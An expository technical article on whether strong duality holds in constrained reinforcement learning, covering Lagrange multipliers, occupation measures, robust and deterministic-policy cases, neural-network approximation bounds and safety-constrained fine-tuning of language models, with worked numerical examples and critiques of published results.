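# Does strong duality matter when training neural network policies under constraints?

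## Constraints, multipliers and the duality gap

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. One score is often not enough. A delivery robot should arrive quickly but keep off weak bridges, and a language model should give helpful answers but hardly ever harmful ones. Constrained reinforcement learning measures such demands separately, using a reward that training should maximise and one or more costs that have to stay below stated limits.

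The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace each limit with a penalty. Training penalizes the policy in proportion to the limited quantity, and raises or lowers the penalty's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, until the limit holds. Duality theory studies when the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the original one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two values are equal for constrained reinforcement learning, under mild conditions, when the choice of policy is not restricted to a particular class. In practice, engineers use neural networks, which can represent only some policies, and train them by approximate methods on samples. It is not obvious how much of the result still holds in that setting.

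### Policies, costs and limits

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy may randomize. In a Markov decision process, the policy picks an action at each step and receives a reward, and the next state depends (perhaps randomly) only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds costs and limits on those costs.

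Paternain and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent on a small grid that has to cross a river by one of two bridges. The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step spent elsewhere. The shortest route uses an unsafe bridge, so the designers require the agent to avoid that bridge with 99 percent probability. This is equivalent to assigning a cost of 1 to crossing it and limiting the expected cost to 0.01.

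Because an episode may run for a very long time, the usual theory discounts the future. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one, and if no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is then

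R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where s and a are the states and actions, and E averages over everything random: the starting state, the policy's choices and the way the environment responds. C(π) is the same sum with the cost c in place of the reward r. With a limit d, the constrained problem is

maximize R(π) over the allowed policies, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

P* denotes the constrained problem's optimal value. Many authors instead write the constraint as a secondary reward that must reach some minimum level. Flipping the sign converts one form to the other.

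### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrangian subtracts λ for each unit of cost above the limit and adds λ for each unit below it. This is useful in practice because, for a fixed λ, maximizing the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the combined reward r − λc, so any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can be used.

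The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of the Lagrangian over all allowed policies for a given multiplier λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ), and D* is that minimum value.

The dual problem minimizes D(λ) because every D(λ) is an upper bound on P*, and the smallest bound is the tightest. For any policy that respects the limit, the excess C(π) − d is zero or negative, so the term −λ(C(π) − d) is zero or positive, and R(π) ≤ L(π, λ). Since D(λ) is the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies, L(π, λ) ≤ D(λ). Therefore R(π) ≤ D(λ) for every policy within the limit and every multiplier, including the best of each, so P* ≤ D*. This result is called weak duality, and it doesn't require convexity. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the same argument in *Convex Optimization* for minimization problems, where the inequalities are reversed.

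The dual problem is also easy in a way the original is not. Each policy contributes one straight line in λ, with slope d − C(π), and D(λ) is the maximum of these lines at each λ. D is therefore convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The search has one dimension per constraint, however many parameters the policy has.

The duality gap is the difference D* − P*, and strong duality means that this gap is exactly zero. Unlike weak duality, strong duality can fail. The familiar guarantee covers convex problems, roughly those in which blending two acceptable solutions gives another acceptable solution that does at least as well as the blend of their scores. Constrained reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy's parameters. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*,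 construct a small CMDP in which both the objective and the constraint set violate the convexity conditions. The zero-gap theorem therefore needed its own proof, which uses the occupation measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair.

The guarantee also asks for strict feasibility, or Slater's condition: some policy must meet the limit with room to spare, C(π) ≤ d − ξ for some positive ξ. Ding and colleagues call this mild, since designers usually know at least one very cautious policy (for a chatbot, refusing every request would often do). Its main service is to keep the price finite. If π̄ is the policy with slack ξ, then under strong duality any optimal multiplier λ* satisfies

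λ* ≤ (P* − R(π̄)) / ξ.

The less room the cautious policy leaves, the higher the price may have to climb.

### Two actions and one limit

The smallest interesting case has one state, one decision and two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, and action B has reward 0 and cost 0. Expected cost may not exceed 0.5.

Suppose first that only deterministic policies are available. Always choosing A breaks the limit, so the best feasible policy is to always choose B, which gives P* = 0. The Lagrangian is 1 − λ(1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.5λ for A and 0 − λ(0 − 0.5) = 0.5λ for B. The dual function is the larger of the two at each λ.

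| λ | Lagrangian of A | Lagrangian of B | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lines cross at λ = 1, where D* = 0.5. The duality gap is also 0.5, so no available policy within the limit can achieve the value D*.

Now suppose the policy can mix, taking A with probability p and B otherwise. Reward and cost both equal p, and the Lagrangian is p(1 − λ) + 0.5λ. This is linear in p, so its maximum is reached at p = 0 or p = 1. The dual function is therefore the same as in the table, and D* is still 0.5. But mixing adds policies between A and B, and the one with p = 0.5 meets the cost limit exactly and earns 0.5. This raises the optimal value of the constrained problem to 0.5, which closes the gap.

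In the same example, mixing allows a maximum reward of d for any limit d between 0 and 1. Loosening the limit by 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 to the reward, and this rate of 1 is the value of λ*. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that, in general, the multiplier is the rate at which the optimal value changes with the limit, wherever that change is smooth. They also show that a limit with slack at the optimum has a multiplier of zero. This happens here if the limit is raised to 1.5, because A then satisfies it without mixing and with slack. At the original limit, the bound on λ* is also exact, since B leaves slack of 0.5 and earns 0.5 less reward than the optimal mixture, and 0.5/0.5 = 1.

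Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, prove that the gap also vanishes for deterministic policies if every individual state has probability zero, as with a position on a continuous line. If the state in the example is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, a policy that picks A below 0.5 and B above it has an average cost of 0.5 without randomizing, because the state is already random.

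### One round of dual descent

Because D(λ) is bowl-shaped, a natural way to minimise it is dual descent, which Paternain and colleagues analyse. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy, as close to optimal as it can get, on the combined reward r − λc, using the current multiplier λ. It then measures the policy's expected cost. If the cost is above the limit, the algorithm raises λ in proportion to the excess; if the cost is below the limit, it lowers λ in proportion to the slack, but never below zero. In the two-action example, with λ = 0 and a step size of 0.4, the first round finds A and measures a cost of 1. This is 0.5 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.2.

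The update moves the multiplier downhill on the dual function, because the function's slope at the current multiplier is the slack d − C(π) of the best policy for that multiplier. Each update requires a full reinforcement learning run. Primal-dual methods reduce this computation by improving the policy only slightly before each change of the multiplier. Both approaches replace the older practice of choosing a fixed weight for the cost by hand. Hand-tuning can be frustrating because a designer usually knows what cost is tolerable but has little idea which weight will produce it. In the example, the policy always picks A at a weight of 0.9 and always picks B at 1.1.

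### Fine-tuning a language model

A language model fits this frame with little adjustment. The state is the prompt x, and the action is the entire response y. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The episode ends after one action, so no discounting is needed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the Safe RLHF formulation (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which a reward model r(x, y) scores how helpful a response is and a separate cost model c(x, y) scores how harmful it is. The constrained problem is to maximize the average of r(x, y) while keeping the average of c(x, y) within a safety budget. Most versions also subtract a KL penalty for moving the response distribution away from that of a fixed reference model. This penalty changes the duality argument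 in useful ways.

The limit can also be set relative to a reference model. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) require the fine-tuned model to beat the reference model's average safety score by a chosen margin. This is mathematically equivalent to an absolute limit, but the margin does not change if the safety scorer adds a constant to the score of every response to some prompt.

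The cost can also measure something other than harm. *ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes models to turn plain-language questions into database queries. The reward is 1 if the query returns the right result and 0 otherwise. Five other conditions, including that the response has the correct format and that the query runs, must each hold with probability at least 95 percent. Each failure has a cost of 1, so each condition becomes a limit of 0.05 on expected cost, with its own multiplier. Training starts from the reference model. Each round takes one policy step with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each round then raises the multiplier of any condition that falls short of 95 percent and lowers the others.

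The same model can also be described token by token, and *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents both descriptions. A token is a word or a fragment of one. In the token-level description, the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and any distribution over whole responses can be factored into next-token probabilities this way. So when reward and cost depend only on the finished response and are not discounted, every policy has the same R and the same C in both descriptions, and the duality gap is also the same.

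Discounting would break the match between the two views. At γ = 0.99, a harm cost imposed at the end of a 500-token response would count for less than 1 percent of its size, so long harmful answers would incur almost no penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practically all implementations set γ to 1, and that discounting may return for agents whose steps are real decisions such as tool calls or web browsing. The views also differ in training. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out the oddity that classical RLHF learns the reward for whole responses but optimizes token by token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) goes further by assigning rewards to individual tokens, which the one-action view does not allow.

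### Five questions inside one claim

A zero duality gap means only that two numbers, P* and D*, are equal. Anyone training a model wants much more than that, and it is easy to read too much into the claim.

The duality gap may not be zero for the policies a network can express, because P* and D* both depend on which policies are allowed, as the two-action example showed. A language model samples its tokens and so can randomize, but it cannot represent every distribution over responses. Chen and colleagues observe that their problem is convex over distributions but generally nonconvex over network parameters, because the layers in between are nonlinear. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) likewise states that for large networks "the exact distributional optimum may be unattainable". Even if the gap is zero for the network's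 policies, the best of them may be worse than the best policy overall. If a crude network could choose A with probability at most 0.2, its constrained value and its dual value would both be 0.2, well below the 0.5 achievable with unrestricted randomization.

Even with the right multiplier, training may not yield a usable policy. At λ = 1 in the example, every mixture of A and B has a Lagrangian of 0.5, so a training run on the combined reward could return "always A", which is optimal for that multiplier but violates the limit by 0.5. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes a related argument about language models, that the Lagrangian guarantee holds only on average over policies, and averaging the parameters of large models can't be expected to average their behaviour.

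A duality theorem compares optimal values, so it doesn't guarantee that training will reach a suitable policy and multiplier, even when both exist. Dual descent assumes a nearly optimal policy in every round, but practical methods update the policy and multiplier together in small steps. Huang and colleagues describe such methods as often unstable, and *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) reports that they often fail to converge.

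The theory also uses exact expectations, which a training run has to estimate from a batch of responses. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, draws several completions for each prompt and updates the multiplier from those. If a model's true failure rate is 5 percent, the rate in a batch of 100 independent responses will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, and the multiplier will respond to that noise just as it would to a real violation.

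The fifth question is whether the constraint captures what it was meant to. A limit on expected cost only limits an average, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* states that its objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". A policy with an average cost of 0.5 could choose A every time on half of all prompts. The scores also come from a learned model that stands in for human judgment, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the learned reward is an inaccurate proxy for what people prefer. A cost model trained on the same kind of comparisons can be wrong in the same way, so a policy can satisfy the limit while producing responses the limit was meant to rule out.

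## Why unrestricted policies have no duality gap

Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero (P* = D*) when policies may assign any probabilities to the actions in each state. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and costs, closed and bounded sets of states and actions, and strict feasibility. To get around the problem's nonconvexity, the proof represents each policy by its occupation measure, the share of time it spends on each state-action pair, because reward and cost are linear in these shares.

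This approach predates its use in reinforcement learning. The proof relies on a fact from Vivek Borkar's 1988 work on a convex-analytic approach to Markov decision processes. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes treats the case of finitely many states and actions as a linear program. Paternain and colleagues state the result for continuous states and actions and connect it to neural networks.

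### Averaging two policies does not average their results

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a two-state problem that shows the difficulty in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The problem can be pictured as a machine that is either running or in service. Each running step earns a reward of 1, and the policy may request service, which begins at the next step with probability q; otherwise the machine keeps running. Service lasts one step. The constraint requires a minimum discounted amount of service, so it is a lower bound on a secondary reward rather than an upper bound on a cost.

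Take γ = 0.5 and, for now, a known q of 0.5. If the policy requests service with probability x at every running step, the discounted running total R satisfies

R = 1 + 0.5(1 − 0.5x)R + 0.25(0.5x)R,

because the machine earns 1 now and is then either running at the next step or in service and running again one step later. Solving gives R = 8/(4 + x). The two totals always add up to 2, so the service total is 2x/(4 + x).

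| Policy | Chance of requesting service | Running total | Service total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never request | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always request | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 1/2 | 1.778 | 0.222 |
| Blend of the two occupation measures | 4/9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Averaging the results of the two extreme policies gives a running total of 1.8 and a service total of 0.2. Requesting service half the time earns a running total of less than 1.8, so the objective is not concave.

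The last row does hit the midpoint, which follows from the occupation measures. A policy that never requests service spends all its discounted time running without a request. A policy that always requests service spends 80 percent of its discounted time running with a request and 20 percent in service. An equal blend of the two measures therefore has 50 percent running without a request, 40 percent running with one and 10 percent in service. The blended policy requests service with probability 40/90, or 4/9, when running. This is less than half because the always-request policy spends less time running.

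### From time shares to a zero gap

Write ρ(s, a) for the occupation measure of a policy π:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Since rewards are bounded, one can regroup the expected reward by state-action pair instead of by time step, which gives

R(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a),

and the same formula with c in place of r gives C(π). (Integrals replace the sums when states and actions are continuous.) Both totals are now linear. All the nonlinearity sits in the map from a policy to its occupation measure.

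The next step is to show that the set of occupation measures is convex, so that a blend of two of them always belongs to some policy. For finite problems, Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write out the equations that define this set. No share may be negative, and the time spent in each state must balance:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′).

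Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s from s′ after action a′. The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side splits that time into visits that start there and visits that arrive from earlier states. These equations are linear in ρ, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution.

Every solution also comes from an actual policy, namely

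π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′, and the choice of action in states with no visiting time is arbitrary. With the policy fixed and γ below 1, the balance equations have only one solution, so this policy must reproduce ρ. For continuous problems, Paternain and colleagues cite Borkar's theorem that the set is convex and compact.

Now let P(d) be the best reward attainable under a limit d, so that P* is its value at the actual limit. Take two limits d₁ and d₂ with optimal policies π₁ and π₂, and blend their occupation measures in proportions α and 1 − α. By linearity, the policy with the blended measure has a cost of at most αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂ and a reward of exactly αP(d₁) + (1 − α)P(d₂). The best policy under the intermediate limit does at least as well, hence

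P(αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂) ≥ αP(d₁) + (1 − α)P(d₂).

So P(d) is a concave function of the limit. (If no policy meets one of the two limits, its value counts as minus infinity and the inequality is trivial.)

Paternain and colleagues finish by citing a known result, Fenchel-Moreau, that turns concavity and strict feasibility into a zero gap. The reason is easy to see with one cost. A concave curve lies on or below its tangent lines. Let λ* be the slope of a tangent at the actual limit d. It cannot be negative, since loosening a limit never lowers the best reward. Any policy π meets a limit equal to its own cost, so

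R(π) ≤ P(C(π)) ≤ P* + λ*(C(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ P*. This holds for every policy, so D(λ*) ≤ P*. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so the two values are equal. With several costs, a tangent plane replaces the line.

The argument is short for finite problems. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) rewrites the constrained problem as a linear program over occupation measures and applies linear-programming duality. With one constraint, an optimum lies at a corner of the set of occupation measures or on an edge between two corners. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, so mixing at most two deterministic policies is enough to achieve the constrained optimum.

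Paternain and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically on their two-bridge grid. They used Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the exact best route for each multiplier, and the measured duality gap fell effectively to zero under dual descent.

### Whether strict feasibility assumes the answer

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Paternain and colleagues objected to its assumption of strict feasibility, known as Slater's condition. The reviewer noted that the condition is usually applied to problems with convex constraints, which these are not, and that it already implies a zero duality gap in those problems, so on this reading the theorem assumes its own conclusion.

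The proof answers this objection. It uses the condition only to mean that some policy meets the limits with slack, and slack alone does not close the gap. In the two-action example with deterministic policies, action B left slack of 0.5, but the gap was still 0.5 because P(d) was not concave. For unrestricted policies, the proof derives concavity from the occupation measures. After the authors' rebuttal, the reviewer agreed that the result was non-trivial.

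Slack guarantees that P has a tangent with a finite slope at the cost limit. Suppose there is a single decision, an action a between 0 and 1, with reward √a and cost a. Then P(d) = √d, which has infinite slope at d = 0. If the limit is exactly 0, the only permitted action is a = 0, and P* = 0. The dual function is 1/(4λ) for every λ of at least 0.5, so it approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, and there is no optimal multiplier for training to find. This doesn't happen in finite problems, because P(d) then consists of straight pieces and has a finite slope wherever any policy meets the limit. In that case, slack only helps to bound the multiplier's size.

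The reviewer also remained concerned that assuming a policy with slack exists is a strong assumption when designers can set the limits however they like. The proof does not address this objection. A single ceiling on harm usually leaves room for a very cautious policy, but a ceiling on harm combined with a floor on helpfulness may leave no policy with slack, or no policy at all. Designers therefore have to check the assumption for each set of limits.

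### Why the argument stops short of networks

Concavity requires that, for any two allowed policies and any weighted average of their rewards and costs, there is an allowed policy that does at least as well on both reward and cost. Such a policy always exists when policies are unrestricted. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent it, and the usual ways of combining two networks do not produce it.

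Averaging the networks' output probabilities goes wrong for the same reason as in the machine example, and the error can be much larger for text. Suppose one language model always gives a certain ten-token answer and another always gives a certain ten-token refusal. The two texts differ at every position, and each model supplies its own next token whatever came before. Blending the response distributions equally gives the answer half the time and the refusal half the time. Averaging the next-token probabilities instead chooses between the two texts at random at every token, so each complete text appears with probability 1/1024 and about 99.8 percent of responses mix tokens from both. The correct blend weights each model's next-token probabilities by how likely that model was to have written the text so far, so the refusing model's weight drops to zero after one token of the answer.

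Averaging weights has even less justification. A network with two weights, u and v, might choose action A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−uv)). If both weights are 2, or both are −2, then uv = 4 and the network picks A about 98 percent of the time. Averaging the weights of these two identical policies gives u = v = 0, and the resulting network picks A only half the time.

The duality gap depends on which rewards and costs the policies can attain, not on how the weights encode them, so nonconvexity in the weights does not by itself create a gap. Ying and colleagues prove strong duality for a problem that is nonconvex in the network's parameters. They assume that the network's occupation measures come arbitrarily close to every possible one, which restores the unrestricted case. Real networks satisfy this assumption only approximately, and bounding the resulting loss takes a separate argument.

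### Convex objectives and deterministic policies

The proof doesn't require linearity. Ying and colleagues allow any concave objective and any convex constraint on the occupation measure. A weighted average of two measures then has an objective value at least as high as the weighted average of their objective values, and a constraint value no higher than the weighted average of their constraint values. P(d) therefore stays concave, and strict feasibility again ensures that there is no duality gap.

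This covers goals that no fixed reward per step can express. In one example, a learner imitates an expert by minimizing the distance between its occupation measure and the expert's, subject to a limit on expected cost. The inner problem is harder, because with a curved objective, the effective reward for each state-action pair depends on the current occupation measure. The reward therefore changes with the policy, even when the multiplier is fixed.

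Deterministic policies need a different argument because their occupation measures do not form a convex set. Rozada and colleagues prove a zero gap for them using the set of pairs of reward and constraint value that these policies can attain. By a theorem of Feinberg and Piunovskiy, this set is convex and identical to the set for all policies when every individual state has probability zero. Again, the deterministic policy that attains a weighted average of two such pairs is not the average of the two original policies. The theorem does not apply to a language model that always picks its most likely token, because prompts and partial responses are discrete strings, some of which have positive probability. In finite problems, finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is also NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

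### Worst-case dynamics

Suppose now that the machine's owner does not know q, only that it lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and wants guarantees that hold throughout that range. Robust constrained reinforcement learning evaluates each total under the dynamics that make it smallest. Prompt service (q = 0.75) is the worst case for running time, and slow service (q = 0.25) is the worst case for service time. The two totals become

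running: 16/(8 + 3x), service: 2x/(8 + x).

Ma and colleagues use this problem to prove that strong duality can fail, though their printed numbers need a correction. They require a service total of 1 and report a gap of 21/22, but no policy can meet that requirement because the highest worst-case service total of any policy is 2/9, at x = 1. The construction works with a requirement of 1/9.

Meeting 1/9 takes x ≥ 8/17. Running time falls as x rises, so the best choice is x = 8/17, which gives P* = 17/10 = 1.7. The Lagrangian is the running total plus λ times the service total in excess of 1/9. Ma and colleagues show that its maximum over x always lies at one of the extremes:

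- at x = 0 it is 2 − λ/9;
- at x = 1 it is 16/11 + λ/9.

The maximum of these two is minimized where they cross, at λ = 27/11, so D* = 19/11 ≈ 1.727. The gap is 19/11 − 17/10 = 3/110, or about 0.027. The problem is strictly feasible, since x = 1 satisfies the constraint with slack 1/9.

The gap is small, but it shows which step of the proof fails. For a known q, the policy whose occupation measure is an equal blend of "never request" and "always request" uses x = 2/(4 + q). This is 8/17 when q = 0.25 and 8/19 when q = 0.75, so no fixed x gives the blend for both values of q. The constraint forces the higher x, and the running total, evaluated under prompt service, then falls short of the blend's.

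A policy with a memory can avoid this. Suppose the machine's controller tosses a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to request service always or never. For every q, its totals are the averages of the totals under those two policies. Its worst-case service total is therefore 1/9 and its worst-case running total is 19/11, which equals D*. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, given strict feasibility, strong duality holds if the controller is also allowed to pick a deterministic policy at random and follow it for the whole episode. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, because the classical definition lets a policy depend only on the current state. A practical objection is that half of the machines would never receive any service.

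The same trick also closes the duality gap in an example from *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which limits the highest cost reached during an episode instead of the total. With γ = 0.9, the agent either quits at each step, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continues, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. If it quits with probability p at each step, its expected peak cost is (1 − p)/2, since continuing once is enough to reach the peak. A limit of 0.4 requires p ≥ 0.2, and the best reward is then 180/7, or about 25.7. The dual value is 64.8, at a multiplier of 152. But an agent that quits at once in 20 percent of episodes and never quits in the others also has an expected peak cost of 0.4, and it earns 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 80 = 64.8, which equals the dual value.

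These counterexamples apply to controllers that see only the current state, so they matter less for language models, which condition on all the text so far. A policy that sees its whole history can imitate tossing a coin once to choose which of two policies to follow for the episode. At each step, it weights each policy by how likely that policy was to have taken the past actions. These weights do not involve the transition probabilities, so the same imitation works under all dynamics at once. An unrestricted language model would therefore keep a zero duality gap even under worst-case user replies or a limit on expected peak cost.

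### Robust training without a multiplier

For such controllers, Ma and colleagues propose Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), which never forms a Lagrangian. It builds on an earlier method, CRPO, that improves the reward while all constraints hold and otherwise improves a violated constraint. Near the boundary CRPO can swing back and forth, and it keeps no record of the best acceptable policy it has passed. RRPO adds a floor on the reward, which it treats as one more constraint. In each round it estimates the worst-case value of the reward and of every constraint, and then does one of the following:

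- If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance δ, it takes a policy step that raises that constraint's worst-case value.
- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below the floor, it takes a step that raises the reward.
- If everything is within tolerance, it saves the policy as its candidate output and resets the floor to that policy's reward.

A policy step multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated long-run value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. As written, the published pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged in the third case, so that case would recur in every later round. A working implementation has to take a reward step in that case too.

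The convergence guarantee requires accurate value estimates and a minimum visiting rate for every state. After T rounds, the expected reward falls short of the best by at most a term of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest difference between any two transition rules in the uncertainty set. The permitted constraint violation has the same form. An earlier version of the paper left out the c term, an error that came to light in discussion on the reviewing site OpenReview. The term can be large. In the machine example, c is 0.5 and the duality gap is only 0.027, so the guarantee does not show that RRPO would beat a multiplier method there. Ma and colleagues also note that a nonzero gap does not rule out a primal-dual method converging to the best policy.

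The RRPO experiments are more informative about robustness than about duality. On a small grid with slippery ground, RRPO learned a longer, safer path while CRPO took the risky shortcut, but neither method uses a multiplier, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of a duality gap. The relevant comparison uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on energy use, where RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust primal-dual method. A duality gap could explain this result, but nobody measured the gap in this task, and unstable multiplier updates could produce the same difference.

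Other methods also avoid multipliers. According to *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), a method by Kitamura and colleagues relies on a binary search, which needs very many samples and can fail when value estimates are noisy. Ganguly and colleagues avoid the search by minimizing the larger of a scaled-down loss and the constraint violation. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues adapt this method to peak costs and prove that a large enough scaling factor keeps the violation below any chosen tolerance.

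## How much a limited network can cost

Paternain and colleagues extend the zero-gap theorem to neural networks by assuming that a network can approximate every policy to within an error ε. They conclude that there is "(almost) no price to pay" for using a network. The gap it introduces depends on ε, the multipliers and the task's time horizon, and their formula underestimates this gap when the horizon is long.

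### How small errors in actions add up

A network is an ε-universal parametrization if, for every policy π, some setting θ of its weights satisfies

Σₐ |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε in every state s.

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The sum is 0 if the two policies agree in that state and 2 if they never choose the same action. For example, a network that chooses between two actions but cannot assign either one a probability below 0.005 has ε = 0.01, because each probability may be off by 0.005.

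A wrong action can lead to states that the intended policy rarely visits, so errors may build up over an episode. Paternain and colleagues prove a lemma that limits this effect. Let eₜ be the same sum of absolute differences, taken over all state-action pairs at step t. At the first step, e₀ is at most ε. At each later step, the two policies arrive with state probabilities that differ by at most eₜ₋₁, because the environment responds to both in the same way, and the new choice of action adds at most ε. So eₜ is at most (t + 1)ε. Weighting step t by (1 − γ)γᵗ and adding up gives a bound on the difference between the occupation measures:

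Σ |ρ(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the right side is 1, which is half of the largest possible difference.

### A missing factor in the published bound

Write P_θ* for the best reward of any network policy within the limits, and D_θ* for the dual value when only network policies are allowed. The bound that Paternain and colleagues publish is

P* ≥ D_θ* ≥ P* − (B_r0 + ‖λ‖₁ B_r) ε/(1 − γ).

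B_r0 is the largest possible size of the reward at a single step, and B_r is the same limit for the constrained quantities. ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. Suppose B_r0 and B_r are both 1, ‖λ‖₁ is 5, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The bound then allows a loss of 6, which looks tolerable because total rewards can reach 100.

The proof does not support this figure. The lemma concerns occupation measures, whose shares add up to 1, whereas the total reward is the average reward under those shares multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The paper includes this factor when it writes the constrained problem as a linear program, but its appendix leaves the factor out when it turns a difference in occupation measures into a difference in Lagrangians. A companion paper by Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via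 Primal-Dual Methods*, contains the same omission. With the factor restored, and the stricter problem adjusted to match, the lower bound becomes

D_θ* ≥ P* − (B_r0 + ‖λ‖₁ B_r) ε/(1 − γ)².

If the multipliers still add up to 5, the possible loss is now 600 on a scale of 100, so the bound is vacuous. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, a slightly more careful estimate halves the figure, which doesn't help much. Bringing the loss back down to 6 would take an ε of 0.0001. (The published formula is correct for totals rescaled to an average per step, but then the loss of 6 is on a scale of 1.)

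A small example shows that the published bound is false as well as unproved. A machine earns 1 per step until its controller presses the wrong one of two buttons, after which it earns nothing. There is also a cost limit, so loose that every policy meets it with plenty of room, which makes the multiplier zero. The best unrestricted policy never presses the wrong button and earns 100. The network from the earlier example presses it with probability at least 0.005 at every step, so its best total V satisfies

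V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.995 V,

which gives V ≈ 66.9. Since the limit plays no role, D_θ* is also 66.9, but the published bound requires at least 99.

The corrected bound is close to the actual loss here when ε is small. With ε = 0.0001, the network loses about 0.49. The published formula gives a bound of 0.01, and the corrected one gives 1, or 0.5 with the more careful estimate. The bound therefore needs the square in its denominator for such tasks. A single mistake can reduce future reward by up to 1/(1 − γ), and there are about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which to make one.

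No reviewer mentioned the omission in the published NeurIPS reviews. One reviewer of the paper by Paternain and colleagues reported finding no mistakes in this part but called "almost no price" an exaggeration, since γ is usually close to 1 and even ε/(1 − γ) can then be large. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), which replaces expected totals with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, reuses the ε/(1 − γ) term unchanged. After the correction, the loss is still proportional to ε, but the constant is 100 times larger at γ = 0.99.

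### The gap among the network's own policies

Even the corrected bound compares D_θ* with P*, the optimum over unrestricted policies. The duality gap of the network's constrained problem is D_θ* − P_θ*, which can behave differently. The earlier choice between A (reward 1, cost 1) and B (reward 0, cost 0), with expected cost limited to 0.5, shows this for three networks of different ability.

| Policies the network can express | P_θ* | D_θ* | P* |
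|---|---|---|---|
| A with any probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always A or always B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A with probability at most 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the deterministic network, D_θ* equals P*, so the gap the theorem bounds is zero, but the best policy within the limit earns no reward.

Bounding the gap among network policies requires a lower bound on P_θ*. The network's approximation of the best policy may slightly exceed the limit, but aiming for a stricter limit leaves room for the approximation error. With one cost, approximation can change the total cost by at most κ = B_r ε/(1 − γ)².

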